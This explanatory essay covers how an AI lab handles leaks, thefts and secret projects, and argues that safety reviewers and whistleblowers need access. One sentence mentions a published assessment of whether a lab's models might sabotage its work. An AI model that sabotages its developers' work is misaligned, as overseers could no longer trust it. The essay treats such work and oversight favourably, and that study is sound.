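Sooner or later Rosa Osei, Alpine's coordinator, will hear that somebody outside the project knows something they shouldn't. If a member let a fact slip to one person, she may be able to contain it by talking to that person. If the secret has appeared in the press, she can't contain it, and has to work out what is still worth protecting and where the story came from. If someone stole it, she needs to save the evidence and close the thief's accounts before the thief learns that anyone has noticed. Treating a slip like a theft will frighten people into hiding the next one, and too mild a response to a theft may give the thief time to finish.

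### A slip to one person

Suppose Tomas Lind, who prepares Alpine's training runs, has dinner with an old classmate at a conference and remarks that his team no longer needs half its machines. Later he realises what he has said and wants to phone her and ask her to forget it. Conjecture gave its staff almost exactly this case as a training example. It advised them to tell the project lead and the coordinator before going back to the listener, and to decide with them what to do. It didn't set a general rule for what should happen next, because so much depends on the circumstances.

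Lind should wait because a worried phone call would show his friend that the remark mattered. She may have taken it as small talk and forgotten it by morning. Osei may also know something Lind doesn't, for instance that the friend is about to join a competitor.

The steps are:

1. Lind notes what he said, where, and who else could have heard.
2. He tells Osei and Ines Moreau, the project lead, the same day.
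3. They work out what the listener could have understood from it.
4. Osei decides whether anyone should speak to the listener, and who.
5. Osei records the slip and the decision.

| What the listener learned | What Osei should do |
|---|---|
| That Lind is busy until March | Log it and leave the listener alone |
| That his team needs fewer machines | Usually leave the listener alone, but record the name |
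| That a new recipe has halved the cost of training | Ask the listener to keep it quiet, without adding detail |
| How the recipe works | Brief the listener on the rules, ask for a signed agreement, and list them |

Someone who learns the recipe by accident belongs on the list of people who know about Alpine but may not hear more, alongside former members such as Daniel Roth. If Osei put Lind's friend on the main list, other members would assume they could discuss the project with her.

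In the American military's special access programmes, security officers interview anyone who has accidentally seen secret material to find out how much they took in. The Department of Defense then has the person sign an "inadvertent disclosure statement". People who hold clearances must sign, because they already have a lifelong duty to protect secrets, but officials can only ask others to sign. A laboratory can likewise insist on an employee's silence, but Lind's friend owes it nothing and may refuse. Whoever interviews her should ask what she remembers of the evening, not whether Lind mentioned the new schedule, because that question would be a second leak.

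The department's procedure also covers police, paramedics and firefighters who see secret material during an emergency, a situation few laboratories have considered. Security staff interview these responders and review any body camera recordings.

The department also requires people to report an incident immediately if they can, and always within 24 hours of discovering it. Suppose a listener who doesn't know a fact is secret has a 20 per cent chance of repeating it in any week. The chance that they have repeated it is about 3 per cent after one day and 36 per cent after two weeks.

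An inquiry official then establishes when, where and how the incident happened, what information it involved, and which people or conditions contributed to it. The official also checks two easily forgotten points, whether the information was still properly classified and whether someone had already released it officially. If Lind's remark was about something the company announced in the spring, Osei does not need to contain it.

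The department allows 30 business days for the final report and another 14 for the decision, about nine weeks in total. That is a quarter of the eight months for which a training technique may stay valuable, so a laboratory should aim to settle a simple slip within a week.

### Why punishing mistakes hides them

Lind will report his own slip only if he expects fair treatment, since his friend is unlikely to tell Osei. Conjecture promised to treat mistakes differently from intentional leaks, and to be especially lenient during the policy's first few months. It wanted employees to admit mistakes quickly so it could improve the rules. Nobody would lose their job for raising a concern in good faith, unless the disclosure was "particularly egregious".

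That exception weakens the promise for serious leaks, which the laboratory most needs to hear about. An employee who has given away the whole recipe can't be sure of keeping their job if they report it. It would be better for the laboratory to promise not to dismiss anyone for an honest mistake that they report within a day, however serious it is. The laboratory could still take the person off the project if they can't keep its secrets.

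Fear of dismissal can make people more careful and still leave the laboratory worse off. Suppose that members make 20 slips a year and report 80 per cent of them, so the coordinator never hears about four. The laboratory then starts dismissing people for slips. Members now make only 15, but they report just 20 per cent of them, so the coordinator never hears about 12.

At Conjecture, the coordinator also decided whether a leak was intentional, and an intentional leak meant immediate dismissal. Members who knew the secret could see how the coordinator reached the decision. If the coordinator was the suspect, the next deputy in line would decide, and the company might bring in outside reviewers. These safeguards are sensible, but employees still had to confess to the person who could dismiss them. The coordinator could instead receive the reports and let someone else judge intent.

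After an incident, the Department of Defense can let a person keep their access with no further action, keep it on condition that they take more training, or keep it but not join new programmes for a time. It can also suspend access, end it for cause or bar the person permanently. Anyone who asks for reconsideration normally gets a full written explanation, along with any supporting documents the law would allow to be released. A senior official can withhold these rights in a particular case by certifying that granting them would do extraordinary damage to national security. A laboratory has little reason to copy that exception, because an accused employee who was on the project already knows the secret.

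METR reviews near misses as well as slips. Near misses happen more often than leaks and nobody has been harmed, so people find them easier to discuss. Alpine's log might look like this:

| What happened | Who may have learned something | What the laboratory changed |
|---|---|---|
| A member mentioned spare machines at a dinner | One university researcher | Members rehearse small talk before conferences |
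| "Training costs" appeared on a meeting-room display | Anyone in the corridor for an hour | Invitations carry only the codename |
| A member almost emailed the settings to a supplier with a similar name | Nobody | The email program warns before sending outside the project |

Most log entries don't need the name of the person who slipped, because Osei is looking for conditions that will lead someone else to make the same mistake. The log needs the same protection as the access list, since a spy could use it to learn where the laboratory is careless. The Department of Defense includes lessons from incidents in its annual training. A laboratory can do the same by reading out three or four entries with the project details removed.

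### A story in the press

Suppose a news site reports that the laboratory has found a way to train models for half the usual cost. Friends and reporters will start questioning Alpine's members within the hour, so Osei should contact the members before she looks for the source. Usually they should still decline to comment, because a rumour becomes much more useful to a rival once an employee confirms it. She should also check each fact in the story against the project's grades. The size of the saving is now public, but if the story doesn't include the settings, they are as valuable as before. Former members need the same guidance, or Roth may read the headline and conclude that he is free to talk.

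The laboratory's lawyer should then check whether the law protects the disclosure, as it does some reports of wrongdoing. If it doesn't, an investigator can start with the access list and narrow it by checking when each person had access and which parts of the project they knew. For example, if the story includes a result from August, Roth, who left in June, could have supplied it only if someone kept talking to him after he left.

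A second leak can narrow the search further. Suppose 30 people were listed as knowing the first secret, 25 were listed as knowing another that leaked a month later, and four were on both lists. If one person leaked both secrets and the lists are complete, the investigator has only those four people to consider.

But in a company of 200 people, two lists of that length would share about four names by chance (30 × 25 ÷ 200 = 3.75), so an overlap of four is not in itself suspicious. If the investigator thinks it equally likely that the stories had one source or two different ones, the chance that any one of the four leaked something is about 16 per cent. That is far higher than the 2 per cent or so for people on only one list, but each of the four is still probably innocent. Their chance of guilt is lower still if the source may have been someone on neither list, such as an administrator.

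Some people will also be in every overlap because of their jobs. Osei is on all the lists, so comparing them could never clear her, and a third or fourth leak would make her look more suspicious. Somebody else should therefore run the inquiry, or at least check her part in it. Senior researchers who work on many projects have the same problem.

### Marked copies

When the leak is a document, the laboratory may be able to tell whose copy it was. Before Moreau sends out a two-page summary, she writes two versions of each of five sentences. One sentence might read "the run took nine days" in some copies and "the run lasted nine days" in others. Each recipient gets a different combination, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, enough for 32 people. If a newspaper prints all five sentences, Moreau can look up who received that combination. If it prints only three of them, up to four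 copies would match.

Paraphrasing defeats the method completely. A reporter who wants to protect a source will avoid quoting the document, and a source can ask a chatbot to reword it in seconds. Marks also don't help when someone describes the recipe in conversation.

Two recipients who compare their copies may be able to cast suspicion on an innocent colleague as well as escape it themselves. Call the two versions of each sentence A and B, and suppose that their copies read AABBA and ABBAA. They will see that the second and fourth sentences differ, and can mix the versions to make AABAA or ABBBA. With 30 recipients and only 32 combinations, either one very probably belongs to a colleague. Moreau can reduce this risk by varying more sentences. Fifteen sentences give 32,768 combinations, and if she assigns them at random, a mixed copy has less than one chance in a thousand of matching a particular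 colleague's.

Even a perfect match shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. Lind may have left his on a printer, or someone may have photographed it over his shoulder. Moreau should vary only the wording to mark the copies. If she changes a number in the settings, somebody may waste a week of computing time on it.

### Ames and Polo Step

The CIA's search for Aldrich Ames shows how much a list of people with access can narrow an investigation when there are many leaks to compare. In 1985 and 1986 the agency lost most of its agents in the Soviet Union, and at least ten of them were executed. Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA officer who fled to Moscow, could have betrayed some of them but had not known about others, so investigators looked at who else had access to the lost cases. By 1991 CIA and FBI staff had listed about 200 employees and chosen about 30, including Ames, to examine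 first.

Investigators could not use the list to narrow their search further, because everyone on it had known about the agents for proper reasons. In 1992, a CIA investigator noticed that Ames had made large bank deposits soon after meetings with a Soviet embassy official. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, almost nine years after he started selling secrets. He had passed two lie detector tests during that time.

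The Pentagon had much less information to work with after a leak from Polo Step, a compartment created in the late 1990s for plans against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the military also used it to plan the invasion of Iraq. Officers passed information around the Pentagon until it reached somebody who gave it to William Arkin, a researcher who wrote about it in the *Los Angeles Times*.

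General Tommy Franks, who led the planning, wanted everyone in the defence secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to take a lie detector test. That would probably have meant testing thousands of people with a method that Ames had beaten twice. Investigators never found the source. The Ames team could compare many lost cases, each known to a limited group, whereas the Polo Step investigators were dealing with a plan that had spread well beyond the people who needed it. A laboratory's ability to trace a leak therefore depends mostly on how carefully it chose whom to tell and whether it recorded their names beforehand.

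### OpenAI's leak search

AI can do some of this comparison quickly. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the staff give it the text of a news story, and it searches the company's documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It then suggests files or channels that contain the published information and shows who could open them.

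Nobody outside the company knows whether this has caught anyone, or what is special about the version. The Decoder points to a possible clue in OpenAI engineers' public description of an internal agent that answers employees' questions using Slack messages and Google Docs.

Searching for documents that match the leak and listing who could open them would save an investigator days of reading, but like an audit of accounts, it misses anyone who only heard the secret. If the source heard it aloud and 40 innocent people could open the matching document, the search will produce 40 false suspects and a file that seems to prove their connection to the leak.

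Even an accurate system for identifying leakers would mostly flag innocent people if the company used it on everybody. Suppose a company of 5,000 uses a system that flags the source 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other employees. It will flag about 50 innocent people, so anyone it flags has less than a 2 per cent chance of being the source. A laboratory should treat a flag as a reason to look for other evidence, and should let the person see and answer that evidence before taking any action that affects their job.

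Because the tool gives its users access to information about every secret project, the few people who may use it should be on the coordinator's list, and somebody outside the security team should check their searches. Otherwise an investigator could read about Alpine while claiming to look for a leak from another project.

### Theft by someone with access

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Google had limited those secrets to employees who needed them for their work, including Ding, so an access list would have correctly contained his name.

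According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This helped him avoid Google's system for spotting suspicious transfers. He took more than 1,000 files, about three a day. Google had logged the uploads but didn't find them at the time.

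On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files to another personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Google suspended his access and searched his older activity only on 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a start-up. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to China.

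The three weeks mattered because he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer after he had signed the statement. Trial evidence showed that he did so less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Google had the logs it needed on 8 December, and an investigator who searched them back to 2022 that day would have found the first thousand files. When a laboratory finds one unexplained transfer, it should freeze the account and search the person's whole history before accepting any promise to delete the files. A system like METR's, which passes an alert to someone more senior if it is unresolved after 12 hours, would also have helped.

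The badge records also wrongly showed Ding in his American office on 4, 6 and 8 December, when he was in China. Security footage showed another employee scanning his badge, and that employee told Google that Ding had asked them to. A badge record shows only where a badge was scanned, so an investigator should check it against camera footage or logins before using it to accuse or clear anyone.

The records were strongest on what Ding copied and when. Prosecutors also matched those dates with his start-up's progress and told the jury that he uploaded more documents when investors asked for technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. They built the case on 105 documents in seven categories, which shows why a laboratory has to identify its secrets individually if it wants a court to protect them.

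The records were much weaker evidence of whom Ding meant to help. The jury also convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage, which required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In August the judge threw out those counts but upheld the trade secret verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge sentenced Ding on 1 September to a year in prison minus one day. Ding is appealing.

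### A microphone in the meeting room

Ding was entitled to read what he took, but the OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested on 9 October 2026 had allegedly tried to listen to conversations he had no right to hear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the complaint. On about 30 September, staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had hidden it there, wrapped in toilet paper, about two days earlier.

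Prosecutors say cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates before the discovery, and that on 5 October he went in and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and allegedly found his wallet and a similar recorder. He had also allegedly used a company productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. The complaint is only an allegation, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

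If the allegations are true, investigators who relied on the access lists for the projects discussed in that room would have looked at the wrong people, because he was not authorized to join the meetings. Cameras and search logs pointed to him instead. A laboratory that finds a recorder should therefore start by investigating everyone who could enter the room. It should also leave the device in place for a short time, if that is lawful and nobody holds confidential meetings there, since whoever planted it may come back.

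The recorder's contents were encrypted, so finding it did not show what it had captured. In a similar case, Osei could use the room's calendar to list every meeting held while the device was in place, and ask the people who attended which secrets they discussed. She should assume a rival may have heard all of those secrets. If Alpine's settings came up, the laboratory might release a model that uses them earlier than planned, since it can no longer count on keeping its lead. She should keep the list of secrets off the company's calendar and chat until she knows who else can read them.

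## Keeping secret projects open to those who must check them

Suppose the Alpine recipe makes training cheaper but also makes models slightly worse at admitting when they don't know something. The team notices and expects a later stage of training to fix it. Hana Sato, who leads safety testing at the same laboratory, would want evidence of that, but she isn't on the access list and has never heard of the problem. Nobody has lied to her or broken a rule. Ines Moreau, the project lead, never thought of adding her because Alpine's runs don't need her.

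The need-to-know test makes this outcome likely. To justify adding Sato, Moreau would have to say what Sato will do with the information and what will go wrong without it, and nobody can know either until Sato has seen it. The same problem would arise with a lawyer, auditor, director or regulator. The people who control a list may also have the most to lose from an objection, so they may apply the test more strictly to a likely critic than to a helpful engineer.

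Even a company's board can learn of a project only after it becomes public. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter. Toner had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, so she is not a neutral witness. But her account could be true even if nobody meant to deceive the board, because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a modest research preview and its managers may have thought that the directors didn't need to know.

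### Treating oversight as a need to know

American defence rules once treated oversight work as grounds for access to secret programmes. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs (SAPs)* (2013) stated that employees with legal, audit, investigative or oversight duties "must be deemed to have need to know". An older rule, the U.S. Army's *AR 380-5 Chapter XII Special Access Programs*, took the same approach and added that nobody got access simply because of rank, title or position.

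The 2013 wording had a loophole because it gave people checking a project access only "when determined necessary by an access approval authority", the official who decides who joins. An auditor with a recognised need to know still had to wait for that official to agree that the audit required access.

The Department of Defense replaced the instruction in September 2024, and the new version no longer contains the sentence. The department's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) limits each programme to the fewest people necessary, who must contribute to its "execution or oversight". Oversight is still a valid reason for access, but an official must decide that each checker has a need to know.

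Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), a central office asks the deputy secretary each year to approve a list of posts whose holders may have access to every special access programme. The same office runs a process that gives contract auditors, inspectors and similar staff the information they need without detailed briefings. An auditor checking whether a supplier has overcharged, for example, needs to see the contract and the timesheets but rarely the design of the weapon.

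The department's inspector general has a stronger right of access. The Department of Defense's *DoD Office of Inspector General Access to Records and Information* (2024) lets inspectors see and copy records of any classification. They need the right clearances and must apply to the central office before entering a secret programme, but only the Secretary of Defense can refuse them, on grounds listed in law. An official who objects must do so in writing within 15 working days, and the inspector general then has another 15 to send the objection to the Secretary. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* (2013), a commentary on the previous version of these rules, adds that a Secretary who refuses access must justify the refusal in a report to Congress.

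The weak point is that the Secretary may be the person under investigation. Pete Hegseth was investigated over his use of Signal, though the inspector general completed that inquiry and published its findings. Auditors of secret programmes can also make mistakes that few outsiders could notice. In April 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *External Peer Review of the Army Audit Agency Special Access Program Projects* (2026) announced a review of how the army's own auditors audit these programmes.

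A laboratory could borrow the main idea, which is that people close to a project may object to a checker but may not refuse one. If Rosa Osei, the coordinator, thinks Sato should stay out of Alpine, she could have two working days to tell the board why. If the board hasn't answered after five more working days, Sato would get access.

Members also need a way to reach someone who can check the project. The Department of Defense has a separate channel for reports of fraud, waste and corruption in its special access programmes. Every secure facility must display the channel's contact details, and staff can use it without consulting a manager. They are not allowed to use the ordinary hotline for such reports. A laboratory with only a general ethics hotline may leave members to choose between breaking secrecy and saying nothing. Every list should include at least one person who receives complaints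 and does not work for the coordinator.

### What Congress may see

For access by Congress, the department's security manual simply refers to the 2024 instruction, which treats "waived" programmes separately. These are programmes for which the Secretary has decided that the usual reports to Congress would harm national security.

| Who | What they may see |
|---|---|
| Members of the defence and intelligence committees | All programmes within their committee's remit, except waived ones |
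| One staff member from each party on those committees | The same |
| Each committee's chair, senior opposition member, staff directors and one security manager | Waived programmes as well |
| One aide to each of the four party leaders | All programmes |
| Other members of Congress | Programmes that are not waived, after the department consults the committees' leaders |
| The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress | What a specific project requires |
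| Members' personal staff | Nothing |

About five people on each committee can therefore know about a waived programme, and only the Secretary or the deputy secretary can approve access for more. But the Department of Defense must review each year whether a waived programme still needs that status. It must also notify the defence committees in writing and wait 30 days before creating a new top-level group of programmes.

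The department being checked also controls much of how information reaches Congress. Its contractors may not give members of Congress any programme material without the central office's approval. A contractor who thought the department was misleading Congress would therefore have to ask the department for permission to show the evidence.

Access may also be of little use to a checker who cannot consult anyone. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a White House briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not properly evaluate the programme without consulting staff or counsel. He kept a sealed copy of the letter but could do little else. A laboratory director who may read about a confidential project but may not discuss it with an independent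 engineer would be in much the same position.

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, concluded in 1997 that too much secrecy leaves policymakers poorly informed and keeps the government from having to answer for its actions. President Truman, for example, apparently never learned of Venona, an army project that deciphered Soviet spies' messages. He dismissed the spying accusations of the time as Republican politics, although some were true.

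Secrecy can also protect reputations. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy's *Chairman's Foreword* quotes Senator John Kerry, who had helped to review thousands of classified pages about missing soldiers. Kerry thought no more than a couple of hundred still deserved classification, and that many of the documents had been classified "to hide negative political information, not secrets". This was one senator's impression of one set of files, but a laboratory has similar temptations, since a failed safety test and a valuable training trick can be stored in the same folder with the same confidentiality label.

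### The coordinator who sees everything

Conjecture gave two reasons for having one person who could see every secret. Staff needed someone who could discuss dangerous information with them, set standards, and settle unclear cases. The company also wanted whoever set its direction to have an overview of what it was working on and what it was deliberately not pursuing.

These reasons support two different jobs. One is settling unclear cases, which requires knowing the rules well and having time to answer questions. The other is steering the company, which requires knowing what each project could achieve but gives little reason to decide who may join it. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, did both, and he could also veto new members, block a reduction in a project's secrecy, and decide whether a leak was intentional.

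Conjecture applied its rules to senior leaders too, because so much of the policy depended on trust in them. If Leahy were suspected of leaking, Gabriel Alfour, who was next in line, would judge the case.

Alfour had co-founded the company with Leahy, so he was hardly independent, and this safeguard covered only leaks. The published policy has no procedure for an employee who thinks the coordinator is keeping something secret to hide a mistake, and such an employee could not lower the project's secrecy without the coordinator's agreement.

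The arrangement also meant Leahy could not discuss the company's whole strategy with anyone, so a reader of the policy wanted two people to know every secret.

A second person does add risk. In the earlier example of a secret split among three groups of ten, one person who knows all three parts brings the chance of losing the whole secret to 11 per cent, and a second brings it to about 16 per cent. That is a substantial increase, but the second person can notice when the first is wrong. They will do this better if the coordinator can't dismiss them or set their pay, so a director or a senior safety researcher is a better choice than the coordinator's deputy.

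### Should safety staff be on every list?

The case for giving safety reviewers access is strongest for the projects that laboratories most want to hide. A technique that makes models much more capable is valuable to rivals and may also make existing safety tests inadequate. If a reviewer first hears about it a week before release, changing the method will be expensive and her objection will be unwelcome, whereas earlier in the project she could have asked for one more measurement.

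The argument against including safety staff in every project is that they would learn every secret. Managers may also cite OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 as a reason to keep safety staff out, but the case could equally suggest that staff had lost confidence in internal channels. Researchers may also stop writing down their doubts if they know a critic will read every note.

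Suppose a laboratory has ten secret projects, each with 15 members and none sharing a member, and everyone has a 1 per cent chance of leaking all they know. Suppose also one project has a hidden danger, which each safety researcher on its list has a 50 per cent chance of noticing.

| Safety staff on every list | Expected leaks | Chance that one of them gives away all ten secrets | Chance that somebody notices the danger |
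|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Three | 1.8 | 3% | 88% |
| Twelve | 2.7 | 11% | More than 99% |

The table counts a person who leaks ten secrets as ten leaks. With these invented figures, the first three people provide most of the benefit with a quarter of the added leaks. The true benefit is probably smaller, because colleagues from one team tend to overlook the same things. The laboratory should therefore choose three people with different training, at least one of whom is willing to be unpopular.

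Members of such a standing group could read a two-page summary when each project starts and enter any project that worries them, without having to join the daily work. If they needed a specialist, that person could join one part of the project for a few weeks, much as an outside evaluator would.

A register of projects would give the group somewhere to begin. It lists each project without describing the secret:

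| Codename | Lead | Started | People | Share of computing power | Last safety review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine | Moreau | 2 March | 24 | 6% | None |
| Harbour | Stein | 11 May | 5 | 0.1% | 20 August |

Anyone who reads the register in October can see that Alpine has used a lot of computing power for seven months without a review, and can ask why without knowing about the recipe. But the register also reveals how many secret projects exist, so the laboratory should show it only to the standing group and the board.

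Project leads might leave something off the register. An administrator can catch large omissions by comparing the combined computing power used by the listed projects with the total for secret work. This check would miss a project of five people at a whiteboard, but such a project would also be easy to change if somebody objected later.

There is little public evidence about what laboratories do. In 2025 Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage its work, together with a review by an internal team whose job is to challenge such assessments. The review shows that the team could read the assessment, but not whether it could enter every secret project. In October 2026 the company gave METR's evaluators access like an employee's, but this doesn't show who decides what Anthropic's own safety staff may see.

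### What a confidentiality agreement can't forbid

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, left without signing. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it.

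In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's earlier agreements had also required staff to get permission before giving information to regulators. OpenAI later published its policy for raising concerns. A laboratory can drop non-disparagement clauses without losing secrecy, because a promise not to criticise an employer does not protect a training method.

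A month before that complaint, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Newer rules protect reports about only some of these risks.

| | US trade-secret law | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
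|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees, contractors and consultants | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, including former employees and contractors' staff |
| What they may report | A suspected violation of law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act |
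| Whom they may tell | An official or a lawyer, in confidence | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with power over the problem | The company or the authorities, and sometimes the public |

The American immunity comes from the Defend Trade Secrets Act. If Tomas Lind, who prepares Alpine's training runs, suspects a crime, he may give the relevant secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report it. An employer that leaves this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements can't recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues the employee over trade secrets. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety organisations. It also protects Lind only from liability for revealing the secrets, so he would need another law to protect his job.

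SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of the largest models from punishing or silencing covered employees. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

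The act's special protection covers staff, such as Sato, whose job is to deal with serious safety risks. It probably does not cover Lind, although California's general whistleblower law protects him if he reports a suspected violation. A laboratory that keeps Sato off the Alpine list therefore cuts off the person with the strongest protection from the people who have something to report. Putting safety staff on the list adds a critic and also ensures that someone with that protection knows the facts.

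In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A worker may reveal a trade secret if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose a breach, and no contract can remove that right. They may go public only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. Neither the directive nor the American immunity covers a technique that is dangerous but breaks no rule.

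Few researchers will remember any of this when they need it, so the agreement Lind signs for Alpine should state plainly which officials he may contact, that he may consult a lawyer first, and that he needs nobody's permission.

### The strain of keeping quiet

Most members of a secret project will never have anything to report, but they will still be unable to explain at home why they had a bad day. Conjecture thought that staff should accept some of this strain, because secrets are hard to keep. It preferred not to employ people who struggled with secrets, but admitted that it couldn't be so selective and that most people can't predict how well they would cope.

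The company expected more trouble when a person's main project was secret, when the work was frightening or lasted a long time, and when trusted friends were outside the project. Besides adding a friend for support, it considered making sure that nobody had only secret work. A researcher who spends two days a week on an open project has something to discuss at lunch and may have something to publish. The company also considered building secret teams from people who already talked openly with each other. This should reduce slips, but close friends may be slower to challenge or report one another, so such a team needs an outside checker more than most.

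Two colleagues also volunteered to listen to anyone who didn't want to take a problem to the founders. Conjecture did not guarantee any of the other remedies, and it published no evidence about which of them helped.

Adding a friend for support can improve secrecy even though it makes the list longer. Suppose an isolated member has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret, and a supporter who is 99 per cent reliable would raise the member's chance to 95 per cent. The chance that both keep it is then 94 per cent. Adding the supporter would improve secrecy even if the member's reliability rose by only one percentage point.

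A supporter who knows only the outline can help someone who is lonely or exhausted, but can't judge whether the project is dangerous. A member who worries that it is should be able to talk to someone in the standing group without telling Moreau or Osei first. The laboratory should also tell members that they may see a doctor or therapist about the strain, and agree with them on a few sentences that describe the strain without revealing the work.
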